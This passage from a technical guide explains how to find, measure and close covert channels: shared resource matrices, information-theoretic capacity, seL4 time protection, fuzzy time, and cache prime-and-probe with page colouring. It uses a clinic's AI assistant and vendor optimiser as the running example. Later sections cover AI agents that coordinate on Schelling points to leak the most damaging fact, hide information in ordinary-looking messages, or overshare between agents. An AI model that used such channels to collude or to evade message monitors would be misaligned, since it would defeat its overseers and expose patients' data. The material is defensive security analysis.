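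The last step is to find a scenario in which two programs could use the channel, and Kemmerer wrote that this takes imagination and insight. He also used the method on a real design, a secure front end that connects a computer to a network. The method revealed several channels, the fastest of which could carry 5,000 bits a second in the worst case, and the designers changed the front end to block or slow them.

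### A matrix for the clinic

Suppose both programs on the clinic's server can perform every operation in the table below. They share a disk quota, and the system sets a warning when free space runs low.

| Attribute | Open or close bulletin | Save or delete file | Start or end program | Read memory | Check status | Read clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletin: lock | R, M | | | | | |
| Disk quota: free space | | R, M | | | (R) | |
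| Disk quota: low-space warning | | M | | | R | |
| Process table: free entries | | | R, M | | | |
| Cache: contents | | | | R, M | | |
| Clock: time | | | | | | R |

The R in brackets comes from the transitive closure. Saving a file sets the warning according to how much space is left, and checking the status shows the warning, so checking the status also reveals something about free space. Without this step, an analyst might take away the optimiser's right to save files on the shared disk and believe this had closed the channel.

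Every row except the clock's has both an R and an M. The assistant can send a 1 by holding the bulletin open, and the optimiser then finds that it can't publish. This channel runs opposite to the only flow the capability graph allows. The assistant can also fill the quota, or start helper programs until the process table, the system's list of running programs, has no free entries. Either way, the optimiser's next request fails.

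The cache is a small, fast memory that keeps recently used data close to the processor. Whether an item is in the cache affects how long it takes to read but not the value returned, so the cache is a candidate for a timing channel. No program can change the clock, so the clock isn't a channel by itself, but the optimiser needs it as a time reference to use the cache channel.

Gligor reports disk and process-table channels like these in Secure Xenix, a version of Unix with mandatory security rules. In what he calls resource-exhaustion channels, the sender uses up a resource. In event-count channels, it only has to change a number that the receiver can look up. Secure Xenix had an operation that reported the number of free disk blocks, so a sender could signal by emptying or shrinking a file, even when the disk was far from full. The clinic should therefore check whether its status operation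 shows the exact amount of free space or only a warning.

Most of these channels also work from the optimiser to the assistant. Kemmerer's procedure would exclude them in that direction, because the bulletin already gives the optimiser a legal channel. That is reasonable if the only concern is what the assistant might learn, but too lenient if the clinic wants to protect the assistant's decisions, because a full disk can stop the assistant from saving an appointment whatever the bulletin contains.

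### Tracing flows through specifications and code

With a formal specification or the source code, an analyst can trace information from one variable to another. The statement `a := b` moves information from b to a. A conditional statement such as `if v = k then w := b else w := c` also moves information from v to w, because w's value may reveal whether v equalled k.

In syntactic flow analysis, every variable has a security level, and a tool generates a formula for each flow, giving the condition the levels must meet for the flow to be legal. The tool then tries to prove these formulas, and the analyst examines the ones it can't prove. The method catches every flow in the text that leads to a covert channel, but it also raises many false alarms. On SCOMP, a secure system from Honeywell, the tool left 68 formulas unproved, and only 14 of the corresponding flows caused covert channels. Another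 tool reported 117 illegal flows in a twenty-line program, and all but one were false alarms.

The false alarms arise because the variables in covert channels are usually internal to the operating system and have no fixed security level. Gligor gives an example from the message queue code in Secure Xenix. A field in a shared table appears to carry information between levels, but the code checks a caller's access before letting it change or read the field, so the illegal flow never happens. A tool that looks only at the form of the statements doesn't account for these checks.

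Semantic analysis waits to apply the security rules until it is clear which levels a flow connects. Doing this by hand for Secure Xenix took two programmer-years. *Formal Methods and Automated Tool for Timing-Channel Identification in TCB Source Code* (He and Gligor, 1992) describes a tool that automates most of the work for C programs. For each potential storage channel, it lists the shared variable, the operation that changes it, the operation that reveals it and the conditions under which this happens.

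A person must still decide which potential channels are real. For example, starting a new program in Secure Xenix changes the system's table of open files, but only by raising a count in an existing entry. This can't fill the table, so a sender can't use it for a signal that depends on the table being full.

An analyst can also try to prove noninterference and treat each failed step of the proof as a possible channel. Gligor lists as one advantage of this method that it raises no false alarms about illegal flows. Millen is less sure, because the analyst has to specify what each program can see of the system's state, and false alarms return unless the analyst finds the best way to specify it. In 1993 Gligor thought the method might be impractical to apply by hand to a large system, and no automated tools were available for systems of that size. The seL4 proof of 2013 took years of work, but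 it shows that the method is feasible for a small kernel.

| Method | What the analyst needs | Channels the analyst can miss | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared resource matrix | Any description of the system, even a manual | Those that depend on details missing from the description | Some, which the analyst sorts out by hand |
| Syntactic flow analysis | Formal specification or source code | Those in hardware, or in code without a specification | Many |
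| Flow analysis with semantics | Source code and the security rules it implements | Those in hardware | Few illegal flows, but some channels that nobody can use |
| Noninterference | Formal specification or source code | Those that depend on anything outside the model | Few or none, if the analyst describes each program's view well |

The matrix is the easiest of these to start with, and Millen says this is why people preferred it to the flow tools. He adds that it can be used with only a list of commands, but he doesn't recommend it. Gligor's guide supports this warning by comparing a matrix for three variables of the Xenix file system, filled in from the reference manuals, with an automated analysis of the source code. The manuals omitted about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another.

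In *An Experience Using Two Covert Channel Analysis Techniques on a Real System Design*, Haigh, Kemmerer and colleagues (1987) applied the matrix and a version of noninterference to the same formal model of a Honeywell design, the Secure Ada Target. They compared the two methods' strengths and weaknesses and set out criteria for an ideal tool. According to Gligor, they also found that a real operating system doesn't quite achieve noninterference. Using the same model made the comparison fair, but the model was a high-level design, so neither method could reveal channels that appear only in the finished code or hardware.

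### Wray's objection

Kemmerer's two sets of conditions suggest that every channel is either a storage channel or a timing channel. Wray (1991), in *An analysis of covert timing channels*, objected that some channels have features of both. Millen recalls the disk-arm channel as one such case. Its receiver learns a bit from the order in which the disk answers two requests, and Wray described it as a timing channel that programs could exploit through storage.

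The distinction matters because closing a storage channel may leave a timing channel through the same resource. He and Gligor show this with a resource that the sender can use up. The system could withhold the error message that the receiver would get when none is left. But the receiver's request may still take a different amount of time when the resource has run out, so a receiver with a clock can get the same bit. If the clinic stopped reporting a full disk to the optimiser, it would still have to check whether failed and successful saves take different amounts of time.

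Kemmerer had already found an attribute that can carry a signal only to a receiver with a clock. When programs take turns on a processor, the system records whose turn it is. A program can learn from this record only that it is running, which it already knows, so the record is useless as a storage channel. But a receiver with a clock can time the wait for its turn, as in Gligor's shared-processor channel.

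The sources disagree about how far the matrix covers timing channels. Kemmerer presented it as a method for both storage and timing channels, while Young teaches that it works only for storage channels. Gligor says it applies to timing channels in principle but gives no specific help in finding them. Gligor's description seems the fairest, because an R or M doesn't show how long an operation takes, so the analyst has to supply that information.

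He and Gligor also consider Kemmerer's conditions for timing channels too strict. The sender doesn't need a clock, since only the receiver has to measure anything. The sender and receiver also don't need to share an attribute. Suppose the optimiser is waiting behind a backup program, and the assistant uses up the scratch space the backup needs. The backup takes longer, so the optimiser starts late, even if it can't access the scratch space.

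Kemmerer could reply that any two programs on one processor share its response time, which he counted as an attribute. But an analyst working through the table row by row might discard the scratch space because the optimiser can't use it. Jingsha He and Virgil Gligor therefore require only that the sender can change the system's state, that the change can affect the receiver's response time, that the receiver has a time reference, and that the two can coordinate. They add that running other programs to create noise, which is often suggested as a way to block timing channels, can create indirect channels of this type.

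### No proof that the list is complete

Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would find every channel. He listed the leaks he could think of and assumed for the sake of argument that they were enough. Kemmerer wrote that his matrix could make an analyst more confident of having found every channel but did not guarantee that the analyst had found them all.

Wray was more optimistic. He reasoned that Kemmerer's method could find all channels with storage features and his own could find all those with timing features, so together they could find every channel in a computer system. In the journal version, Wray (1992), he presents this a little more cautiously, as something he argues for. Even if his reasoning is right, the result can be no more complete than the analyst's initial description of the system.

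The clinic's table, for example, has no row for the path between the processors and main memory. Gligor describes how two programs running at the same time on separate processors can signal over this path. The sender accesses memory heavily to send a 1 and avoids it to send a 0, while the receiver times its own memory accesses. Giving each processor its own cache doesn't prevent this, because both programs can fill their caches and keep competing for the path. Kemmerer's method assumes a single processor that runs one program at a time, so an analyst who followed it exactly would have no reason to add this row.

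Source code isn't enough to identify the shared resources that can carry a signal, because it doesn't show what the hardware will do. In an example from He and Gligor, one program reads a variable, which brings it from disk into main memory, and another then reads the same variable and measures how long that takes. The second program is a single statement that prints the variable, and nothing in it shows that it will run faster if someone else has used the variable recently.

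There is also a mathematical limit, because no program can decide in every case whether two pieces of code take the same time to run, or whether a potential flow will ever happen. Such a program would solve the halting problem, which is unsolvable. He and Gligor's tool therefore treats any two branches of a program as taking different times, which is the worst case. This causes false alarms but doesn't hide channels, so missing details about the system are the more serious obstacle to a complete list.

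The Orange Book nevertheless required a thorough search for storage channels starting at class B2, added timing channels at B3, and required formal methods at A1. Gligor's guide left the choice of method open but ruled out ad hoc, undocumented ones that evaluators couldn't repeat. It also recommended searching the source code even at B2, where the rules didn't require it.

The equivalent in current US guidance is *SC-31*, part of the catalogue of security controls (SP 800-53) published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under SC-31, an organisation identifies which communications within a system could provide covert channels and estimates the maximum rate of those channels. The organisation chooses whether to cover storage channels, timing channels or both. Three optional additions are to test whether some of the channels are exploitable, to reduce the channels'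 maximum rate to a value the organisation sets, and to measure the rate of some channels in the system's operating environment.

SC-31 doesn't specify how to search for covert channels. NIST considers the analysis meaningful where information might cross between security domains without authorisation, and notes that developers are best placed to find where channels might arise. However, NIST doesn't include SC-31 in any of its standard sets of controls, even the one for high-impact systems. A clinic could therefore adopt the strictest set in full and never search for covert channels between its assistant and the vendor's optimiser.

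## Measure how much a channel carries and how much harm that allows

After searching for shared resources, the clinic's analyst has a list of channels through which the assistant and the optimiser might signal. The analyst can use information theory to calculate how many bits each channel carries, but the harm depends on which bits they are. One bit of an encryption key is almost useless by itself, while one bit about a patient can reveal whether she has a certain disease.

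### Mutual information and capacity

Suppose the assistant fills the disk to send a 1 and leaves it alone to send a 0, but a backup program also fills the disk half the time, unpredictably. The optimiser's attempt to save a file always fails after a 1 and succeeds half the time after a 0.

Call the assistant's bit X and the result of the save Y. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the result, in bits. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty left for someone who knows which bit the assistant sent, so here it measures the noise from the backup. Mutual information is the difference between the two, and capacity is the most that the sender can achieve by changing how often it sends each symbol:

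```
H(Y)   = - sum over y of P(y) log2 P(y)
I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X) = H(X) - H(X|Y)
C      = the largest I(X;Y) over all choices of P(X)
```

If the assistant sends 0s and 1s equally often, a quarter of the saves succeed, so H(Y) is 0.811 bits. A save succeeds half the time after a 0 and always fails after a 1, so H(Y|X) is 0.5 bits. The mutual information is therefore 0.311 bits per attempt. The assistant does slightly better by sending the unreliable 0 only 40% of the time. H(Y) is then 0.722 bits, H(Y|X) is 0.4 bits, and the mutual information is 0.322 bits per attempt. This is the channel's capacity, because no other mix gives more. At ten attempts a second, the channel carries 3.2 bits a second. The backup reduces what the two programs can send by two thirds compared with a noiseless channel, but it doesn't close the channel.

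Symbols often take different lengths of time, especially in timing channels. The analyst then divides the mutual information by the average time per symbol and looks for the mix of symbols that maximizes this ratio. *An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel* (Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang, 1996) considers a shared-processor channel in which the receiver's job takes one unit of time if the sender is idle and two if the sender also submits a job. Without noise, the capacity is 0.694 bits per unit of time, which the sender reaches by using the quicker symbol for about 62% of the symbols it sends. If one unit is 10 milliseconds, that is 69 bits a second.

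Noise can close a channel completely. Millen, in *Covert Channel Capacity*, considers a machine that stores a single bit, which any user can flip and any user can read. If q is the probability that the other users' flips cancel out, the sender's capacity is 1 − H(q), where H(q) is the entropy of an event with probability q. When q is a half, the capacity is zero. But a receiver who knows or controls all the other flips can correct for them, and the capacity is then a full bit. Millen proved that noninterference implies zero mutual information if the sender's inputs are independent of everyone else's. The reverse isn't true, because the flipping machine violates noninterference even when q is a half and the mutual information is zero. He therefore calls noninterference pessimistic, though the pessimism is sensible if an attacker might control the other users.

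### Measuring a channel through a shared kernel

On a real processor, nobody knows the probabilities in advance, so researchers have to estimate them from samples. *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) did this for two programs on the seL4 kernel. Each program's memory had its own part of the cache, so neither program could displace the other's data. But both programs used the same kernel, whose code and data also take up space in the cache.

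The sender sent one of four symbols at random by making one of three system calls or doing nothing. Each system call makes the kernel load a different set of instructions and data into the cache, which pushes out some of the receiver's data. The receiver had already found which parts of the cache this affects, and it counted its cache misses there (reads that had to go to slower memory). It counted 500 to 700 misses for two of the system calls, and 200 to 600 for the third call and for doing nothing.

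With four equally likely symbols, each symbol could carry at most 2 bits. From 255,790 samples, the team estimated a mutual information of 0.79 bits per symbol. Each symbol took 2 milliseconds, so the channel carried 395 bits a second. The capacity may be higher, because the team did not look for a better encoding.

In a finite sample, chance alone makes inputs and outputs look slightly related, so an estimate of mutual information usually comes out above zero even if nothing leaks. Ge and colleagues corrected for this by randomly reassigning the measured outputs to inputs, which keeps the same values but destroys any connection between inputs and outputs, and then estimating the mutual information again. After 100 of these shuffles, they calculated the range in which 95% of estimates would fall if there were no leak. Only an estimate above that range is evidence of a leak, though an estimate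 within it doesn't rule one out.

The team then turned on time protection, which among other things gives each program its own copy of the kernel. The estimate fell to 0.6 millibits (thousandths of a bit), but this was above the shuffled data's upper bound of 0.1 millibits, so the shuffling test still indicates a leak. The team nevertheless wrote that the channel disappears, because they treat anything under 1 millibit as closed or negligible and use the shuffling test only above that.

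The test also changes how to read the measurements for other channels on the same machine. With the defence on, the channel through the cache for address translations measured 16.8 millibits, below the shuffled bound of 23.9, so there was no evidence of a leak. The second-level cache measured 50.5 millibits, well above its bound of 3.7. The team attributed this to the prefetcher, a part of the processor that loads data before a program asks for it. With the prefetcher off, the estimate fell to 6.4, still above the bound of 4.1.

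### What the rates mean for a key

The 1-millibit cut-off is per use, so its importance depends on how often programs can use the channel. At one use every 2 milliseconds, 1 millibit per use is 0.5 bits a second, and the remaining 0.6 millibits per use are 0.3 bits a second.

The US criteria of 1985 set their limits in bits per second. In *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, the Department of Defense called a rate above 100 bits per second high because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It did not think a system should be called secure if it could leak secrets as fast as a common device normally displayed text. It considered rates below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings, since slow channels are often built deep into a system and hard to remove. It also recommended that administrators be able to audit, wherever possible, any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

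| Rate | Bits per second | Time to send a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| Shared kernel, no defence | 395 | 0.3 seconds |
| "High" in the 1985 criteria | 100 | 1.3 seconds |
| "Acceptable" in the 1985 criteria | 1 | 2 minutes 8 seconds |
| 1 millibit every 2 milliseconds | 0.5 | 4 minutes 16 seconds |
| Shared kernel, defence on | 0.3 | about 7 minutes |
| Audit threshold in the 1985 criteria | 0.1 | about 21 minutes |

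These times assume that the sender already has the key and sends nothing else, and that the two programs use a code that reaches the stated rate without errors. The row for the defended kernel also assumes that the estimate of 0.6 millibits is accurate and that each use still takes 2 milliseconds. A real code would need longer for such a short message. But the receiver may not need to receive the whole key, because once it has 88 of the bits, it could try the roughly one trillion remaining combinations.

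By the 1985 standard, the defence turns a high-rate channel into an acceptable one. This helps a lot if the secret is a collection of documents, since leaking a 2,000-character page at 0.3 bits a second would take about 15 hours. It does little to protect a key that stays in use for a day.

### Short secrets

Moskowitz and Kang (1994) show in *Covert Channels* that even a channel with zero capacity can be dangerous. In their example, the sender can transmit one bit without error each time it uses the channel, but each use takes twice as long as the one before. The first use takes 1 clock tick, so n uses send n bits in 2ⁿ − 1 ticks. The average rate falls towards zero as n grows, so the capacity is zero, but the first four bits still arrive in 15 ticks.

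If a tick is a millisecond, the sender needs about a second to send 10 bits and 35 years to send 40. The channel is therefore no threat to a 128-bit key, but it is fast enough to leak a diagnosis. Capacity doesn't reflect this difference because it measures only the rate a sender can sustain over very long messages.

Moskowitz and Kang therefore propose a small message criterion to use alongside capacity. It sets joint limits on a message's length, the time it takes to arrive and how accurately it arrives. Whoever runs the system chooses these limits and can tighten them for more sensitive data. The clinic might decide, for example, that nobody should be able to learn one patient's yes-or-no diagnosis with 90% accuracy within a year. The defended kernel channel would reveal the diagnosis with that accuracy in seconds.

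### A sender that chooses what to leak

The small message criterion still requires someone to decide which short messages would be harmful. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (June 2026), Christian Schroeder de Witt argues that AI agents can make that decision themselves.

He starts from Lampson's bill. If the customer can't calculate the bill and can check only that it looks plausible, her one remaining guarantee is that the owner can learn no more than the bill's hidden capacity multiplied by the number of bills. Now suppose the service and its owner are agents that can reason and share ordinary knowledge of the world. Each can work out which fact about the customer the other would consider most important. Game theorists call a choice that people converge on without communicating a Schelling point. If the customer wants a loan, both agents might settle on whether she is likely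 to default. They can agree on this without using the channel, so the service only has to send a yes or a no.

The limit on leakage still holds, but it no longer shows that the harm is small. According to Schroeder de Witt, that conclusion is safe only if at least one of these is true: the sender is not strategic, the two parties lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on a harmful fact, or the remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact available. If the harm is spread over many bits of a record, ordinary limits on capacity often satisfy the last condition.

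For the clinic, the condition about capacity is hard to meet. If 1% of patients have a disease, identifying which of 1,000 patients have it takes about 81 bits. The defended kernel channel could send that in four and a half minutes.

The condition about the sender also protects less than it seems to. Lampson's service may be malicious, and its programmer can decide beforehand to send the credit score. Schroeder de Witt's claim that an ordinary program has no reason to prefer a credit score to an arbitrary fragment of the record is therefore true only of programs that leak by accident. An agent, by contrast, can choose what to send after reading the data, without having arranged anything with the receiver. On shared knowledge, he cites studies in which language models reliably settled on the same choices in coordination games. Preliminary work suggests that their success depends on shared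 material and repeated interaction, so keeping agents apart might help, but a customer can't easily verify that two agents have nothing to coordinate on.

### Leakage weighted by gain

Researchers in quantitative information flow had already stopped treating all bits as equal. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, explains one reason with an example from Geoffrey Smith, in which a system leaks an entire random 128-bit key in one run out of eight and nothing in the others. The mutual information is only 16 bits, which makes the system look largely secure. Smith instead measured how much the output improves an attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try. That chance rises from 1 in 2¹²⁸ to about 1 in 8, a leak of 125 bits.

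Later work generalised this to g-leakage. The attacker chooses an action, and a gain function g gives each action a value between 0 and 1 that depends on the secret. The leakage compares the best expected gain with and without the channel's output:

```
g-leakage    = log2( expected gain with the output / expected gain without it )
min-capacity = log2( sum over outputs y of the largest P(y|x) for any input x )
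```

The "miracle" theorem states that g-leakage never exceeds min-capacity, whatever the gain function and the attacker's prior knowledge. For the clinic's disk, the largest probability of a successful save is 0.5 and the largest probability of a failed one is 1. These add up to 1.5, so one attempt can raise an attacker's expected gain by at most half. For example, someone guessing a random bit goes from being right 50% of the time to 75%. According to *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016), some attacker can always reach the limit.

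The limit also applies if the sender chooses what to encode. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) proves a version of it for any secret that affects the output only through the channel's input, when the attacker's gain depends on how much probability they assign to the secret's true value.

This is consistent with the strategic argument, because a limit on leakage limits an attacker's gain only as a multiple of what the attacker could expect anyway. A perfect one-bit channel can at most double that expectation. Doubling raises the chance of guessing a 128-bit key from 1 in 2¹²⁸ to 1 in 2¹²⁷, but it raises the chance of guessing a diagnosis that half the patients have from 1 in 2 to certainty. The leakage is the same in both cases but does harm only in the second, which is Schroeder de Witt's point.

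The theorem also requires gains that are never negative. Suppose an insurer gains by dropping a sick patient but loses more by dropping a healthy one, and few patients are sick. Without information, the insurer does best to drop nobody and gains nothing. With one bit about each patient, it can make a profit, which is larger than any multiple of its original gain of zero.

Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that this field weights leakage by an adversary's utility and has studied strategic attackers. But he argues that its analysts fix the gain function in advance, whereas strategic agents pick the most damaging fact themselves. That criticism is fair for an analysis that uses a single gain function, but less convincing against the miracle theorem, which covers every gain function of the permitted kind. His paper is therefore most useful as a warning about how people read confinement guarantees,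 and he presents it as a reinterpretation, not a new theory of communication.

An analyst can't apply the theorem using the mutual information from an experiment such as the one on seL4, because min-capacity can be considerably larger. For the disk, min-capacity is 0.585 bits per attempt, while the ordinary capacity is 0.322.

Both measures also average over many runs, which can hide what happens to one patient. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) gives an example that fits the clinic. Suppose seven patients in eight have no infection, the rest are split evenly between two infections, and a program reveals only whether a patient is infected. Before the program runs, an observer's uncertainty is about 0.67 bits. If the program reports an infection, the uncertainty rises to 1 bit, because both infections are equally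 likely. Subtracting the uncertainty after the run from the uncertainty before it gives a leak of about −0.33 bits, although the observer has just learned that the patient is infected.

Soares and colleagues fix this by judging the observer's old and new guesses against the same probabilities, the ones that apply after the answer is known. The old guess, "no infection", is then certainly wrong and the new one is right half the time, so the leak is positive. A monitor that stops a program when it has leaked too much needs a measure like this.

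### Leakage between AI agents

Recent measurements of AI agents mostly count how often private facts appear in messages, not how many bits a hidden channel carries. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) gave teams of agents tasks in healthcare, finance, law and business, and counted a leak whenever a private fact appeared that the task didn't require. Final answers leaked in 27.2% of runs, and messages between agents leaked in 68.8%. In one healthcare workflow, a scheduling agent returned an appointment confirmation that leaked nothing, but it had sent another agent the patient's complete medical record. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. The count also includes unnecessary sharing between agents of the same system, whether or not anyone outside could see it.

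*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) used 485 of the same scenarios to find out who receives the information. When agents were added to the original two, private facts reached an added agent without permission in 34% to 52% of scenarios. The share of scenarios with any unauthorised disclosure stayed between 60.6% and 62.8% across team sizes, so adding agents mainly increased the number of recipients. The rates also depended on the model. In the larger teams they were 57% to 66% for GPT-5-mini but 9% to 12% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

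The Gemini results also show why an average rate is a poor measure of harm. The model passed on identifiers such as account numbers and dates of birth at most 3.7% of the time, but it passed on criminal histories 63.6% of the time. A clinic that tested only for leaked identifiers would miss the leaks that could hurt its patients most.

Ogundoyin and Ikram also tested whether behaviour leaked the secret. They took 244 pairs of runs that differed only in the secret, which neither run disclosed, and trained a classifier to tell the two apart from features such as the number of tool calls. After five turns, it was right 56.6% of the time, clearly better than with shuffled labels. But the researchers had always generated the same member of each pair first, so the classifier might have detected the order instead of the secret, and the comparison with shuffled labels couldn't rule this out. They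 therefore didn't count the result as a leak. This was less of a problem in the seL4 experiment because its sender chose symbols at random.

Small leaks can add up in longer chains of agents. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) considers agents that each hold a secret and pass their output to the next. It limits the mutual information between each agent's output and its own secret, then derives a bound on how much the final output reveals about all the secrets together. To calculate the bound, each agent's limit is doubled once for every later agent in the chain, and the results are added. Five agents that each leak at most 0.01 bits could therefore reveal up to 0.31 bits.

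The doubling is probably too pessimistic. If the secrets are independent and each agent's other inputs are independent of everything earlier in the chain, the standard rules for mutual information give a smaller upper bound, the sum of the leaks, which is 0.05 bits here. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri found more leakage in longer chains, which is compatible with either bound.

Agents can also hide private information in messages that look ordinary. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) proved that watching the messages generally can't establish how much hidden information they carry. In the paper's test, however, a fixed message format limited the leak about a yes-or-no fact to 0.028 bits.

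## Close or slow timing channels

A timing channel needs hardware that one program can slow down for another, and a clock that lets the second program notice the delay. The clinic can close or slow such a channel by changing how the assistant and the optimiser share the server, or by interfering with the clocks they read.

| Choice | At the clinic | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the shared resource | Run the optimiser on a separate server | The clinic pays for a second machine, and the bulletin must still reach the assistant |
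| Partition it | Give each program its own part of the cache and fixed turns on the processor | Neither program can use what the other leaves idle |
| Reset it between users | Empty the processor's small caches at every switch between the programs | This doesn't help if both programs run at once |
| Hide the clock | Show each program a time that depends only on its own activity | People outside the system still have real clocks |
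| Add noise | Make every clock irregular | The channel gets slower but usually stays open |

A second server is the most reliable choice, and with only two programs it may also be the simplest. It suits a cloud provider less well, because the provider makes money by sharing machines.

A system can partition time as well as space. On Multics, an early time-sharing system, a program could send a signal by varying its demand for the processor. According to Multicians, a website about the system, the scheduler would have had to close this channel by reserving turns in advance for the higher security levels and leaving the processor idle when those levels didn't need their turns.

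### Virtual time

In 1975, Lipner proposed giving each program a virtual time that depends only on its own activity. A simple version would count the instructions the program has run. If the assistant slows the optimiser down, the optimiser's clock slows down too. A thousand memory reads take the same virtual time whether or not the assistant has pushed the data out of the cache, so the optimiser has nothing to decode.

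According to Purdue University's lecture slides *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, Lipner wasn't sure this was possible, because users can also tell time from outside the system. The optimiser's vendor, for example, can look at a wall clock while waiting for the bulletin. To hide a delay from the vendor, the server would have to hold every bulletin until the slowest run would have produced it. Lipner thought a system could close Lampson's storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but closing the covert channel seemed to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty" (quoted in Portland State University, 2007).

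Later systems partly confirm this. Ge and colleagues cite StopWatch, which runs three copies of a system and releases each visible event at the median of the three times. This works but greatly reduces performance. Ge and colleagues consider it infeasible to deny programs access to real time except in extremely constrained settings.

Wu and Ford (2015) built a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, that gives complete operating systems such as Linux a deterministic view of time. Existing software can therefore run on virtual time. An observer with an outside clock, which was Lipner's worry, can still learn something from delays in input and output. The hypervisor paces that input and output, which slows the leak but does not close it.

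### Fuzzy time

Wei-Ming Hu of Digital Equipment Corporation let programs keep a real clock but made it irregular, a technique he called fuzzy time. It became part of Digital's VAX security kernel, which ran virtual machines on VAX computers. Digital designed the kernel for class A1, the strictest in the Orange Book.

The best-documented target was the bus, which connects the processors to main memory. A sender can signal by flooding the bus with requests or leaving it idle. In *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel*, Gray describes an attack in which the receiver gets 1,000 bits a second by counting how many of its own requests get through in each millisecond.

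The receiver needs a way to measure milliseconds. Under fuzzy time, the kernel holds back every event that could serve as a clock, such as a timer interrupt or a notice that the disk has finished, until the next tick of a random clock. The ticks are 20 milliseconds apart on average, so the receiver gets about 50 signals a second. Each processor also has its own random clock, so the sender doesn't know when the receiver's next count begins. The sender could put more into each signal by using more than two levels of bus traffic, but doubling the number of levels adds at most one bit per signal.

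Hu reported that fuzzy time cut the channel to less than 10 bits a second, as measured by an attack that Digital's own analysts wrote and ran. As Gray points out, such a test gives only a lower bound on the capacity, since someone else might write a better attack. Neither Hu nor Gray managed to calculate the capacity itself. Even for a tenth of a second of signalling, that would require finding the best way of choosing among 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs.

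The figure of 10 bits a second may have been too optimistic for the system as a whole. Trostle (1993), in *Modelling a Fuzzy Time System*, predicts a covert channel of roughly 50 bits a second for the same average tick and suggests redesigning the scheduler to close or reduce it. At that rate, a 128-bit key would leak in under three seconds.

Fuzzy time took up 5 to 6% of processor time on benchmarks. Gray expected the delays to be a bigger problem for programs such as databases, because every request waits for one random tick and the answer waits for another. Nobody had analyzed this. Programs also lose access to accurate time, which may make fuzzy time unsuitable for real-time control.

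Another weakness arises if the receiver can quickly write something that the sender reads, because the receiver can then announce each of its ticks and the sender can keep in step. The VAX designers therefore planned to delay reads of shared memory as well. At the clinic, the optimiser could announce its ticks in the bulletin, so the assistant would have to receive the bulletin late.

The random clock also uses more than 1,400 random bits a second. To get that many, the designers accepted a lower-quality random number generator. An attacker who could predict the ticks would undo much of the protection.

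Gray proposed adding the randomness to the bus instead. Every 10 milliseconds, a random bit decides whether the processors compete for the bus as usual or take fixed turns. The channel carries nothing while they take turns, so its capacity is almost proportional to the share of time they spend competing, from zero to just under 700 bits a second. To keep it below 10 bits a second, the processors could compete only about 1.5% of the time. Nearly all the protection would then come from the fixed turns rather than the randomness. The scheme also needs special hardware, and while the processors take turns, none of them can use more than its fixed share of the bus.

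Vattikonda, Das and Shacham (2011), in *Eliminating Fine Grained Timers in Xen*, returned to fuzzy time to protect virtual machines in the cloud. The x86 processors common there have a cycle counter, a far more precise clock than any the VAX designers had to hide. Time protection, which Ge and colleagues built into seL4, instead lets programs keep such clocks and is designed to prevent other programs from affecting what they measure.

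### How a cache reveals another program's accesses

A cache stores data in small blocks called lines. A program can't see which lines are in the cache, but it can find out with a method called prime and probe:

1. The optimiser reads a buffer large enough to fill the cache with its own data.
2. The assistant runs and reads data of its own, which replaces some of the optimiser's lines.
3. The optimiser reads its buffer again and times each read. The slow reads are the ones whose lines the assistant replaced.

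The lines form groups called sets, and the address of a piece of data determines which set it goes into. The pattern of slow reads therefore reveals something about which addresses the assistant used. A corrupted assistant could choose those addresses to encode a message.

A program can also leak in this way without being designed to. Ge and colleagues repeated a known attack on an old version of GnuPG, an encryption program. GnuPG decrypted a file on one processor core while a spy program ran on another and probed a cache the cores shared. During decryption, GnuPG repeatedly called a squaring function, and the gap before the next call was long for a 1 in the secret key and short for a 0. Each call caused activity in cache set 119, so the spy program could read the key from the gaps.

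### Page colouring

The operating system can't reserve cache lines for a program on most machines, but it can choose where in memory the program's data goes. It hands out memory in pages, usually of 4 KiB. In a large cache, the address of a page determines which sets its data can occupy. Pages that can occupy the same sets have the same colour, and the number of colours is:

```
colours = S / (w × P)
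```

S is the cache size, w is the number of lines in each set, and P is the page size. The x86 machine in the experiments had a 256 KiB second-level (L2) cache with 8 lines per set, which gives 8 colours. The Arm machine's L2 cache, with 1 MiB and 16 lines per set, has 16 colours. The x86 machine's first-level (L1) data cache, with 32 KiB and 8 lines per set, has a single colour, so the operating system can't divide it this way.

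If the assistant and the optimiser get pages of different colours, neither can push the other's data out of the coloured cache. When pages were coloured this way, the spy attacking GnuPG no longer detected any activity. But each program is then limited to its share of the cache. The two also can't share pages, even read-only ones, so each needs its own copy of any common code.

### The five requirements

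Colouring leaves several other paths open, so Ge and colleagues list five requirements for time protection.

| Requirement | What could otherwise carry a signal |
|---|---|
| Flush the state inside the core whenever it switches domains | Traces of the last program in the L1 caches, the address-translation cache and the branch predictors |
| Give each domain its own copy of the kernel | The kernel's code and data in the cache, which carried 395 bits a second in the team's experiment |
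| Access any remaining shared kernel data in a predictable way | Whether that data is already in the cache |
| Pad the flush to its worst-case time | The time the flush takes |
| Partition interrupts | A device that one program sets to interrupt another |

Requirement 1 applies to hardware that two domains use in turn. Flushing can't protect a cache that two cores use at the same time, so that cache needs colouring.

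For the second requirement, the team gave seL4 an operation that clones the kernel. The first program to start divides the free memory into pools by colour. It clones a kernel into each pool and starts a program there, then exits. Cloning needs a capability with a special right, which the first program can withhold from the others.

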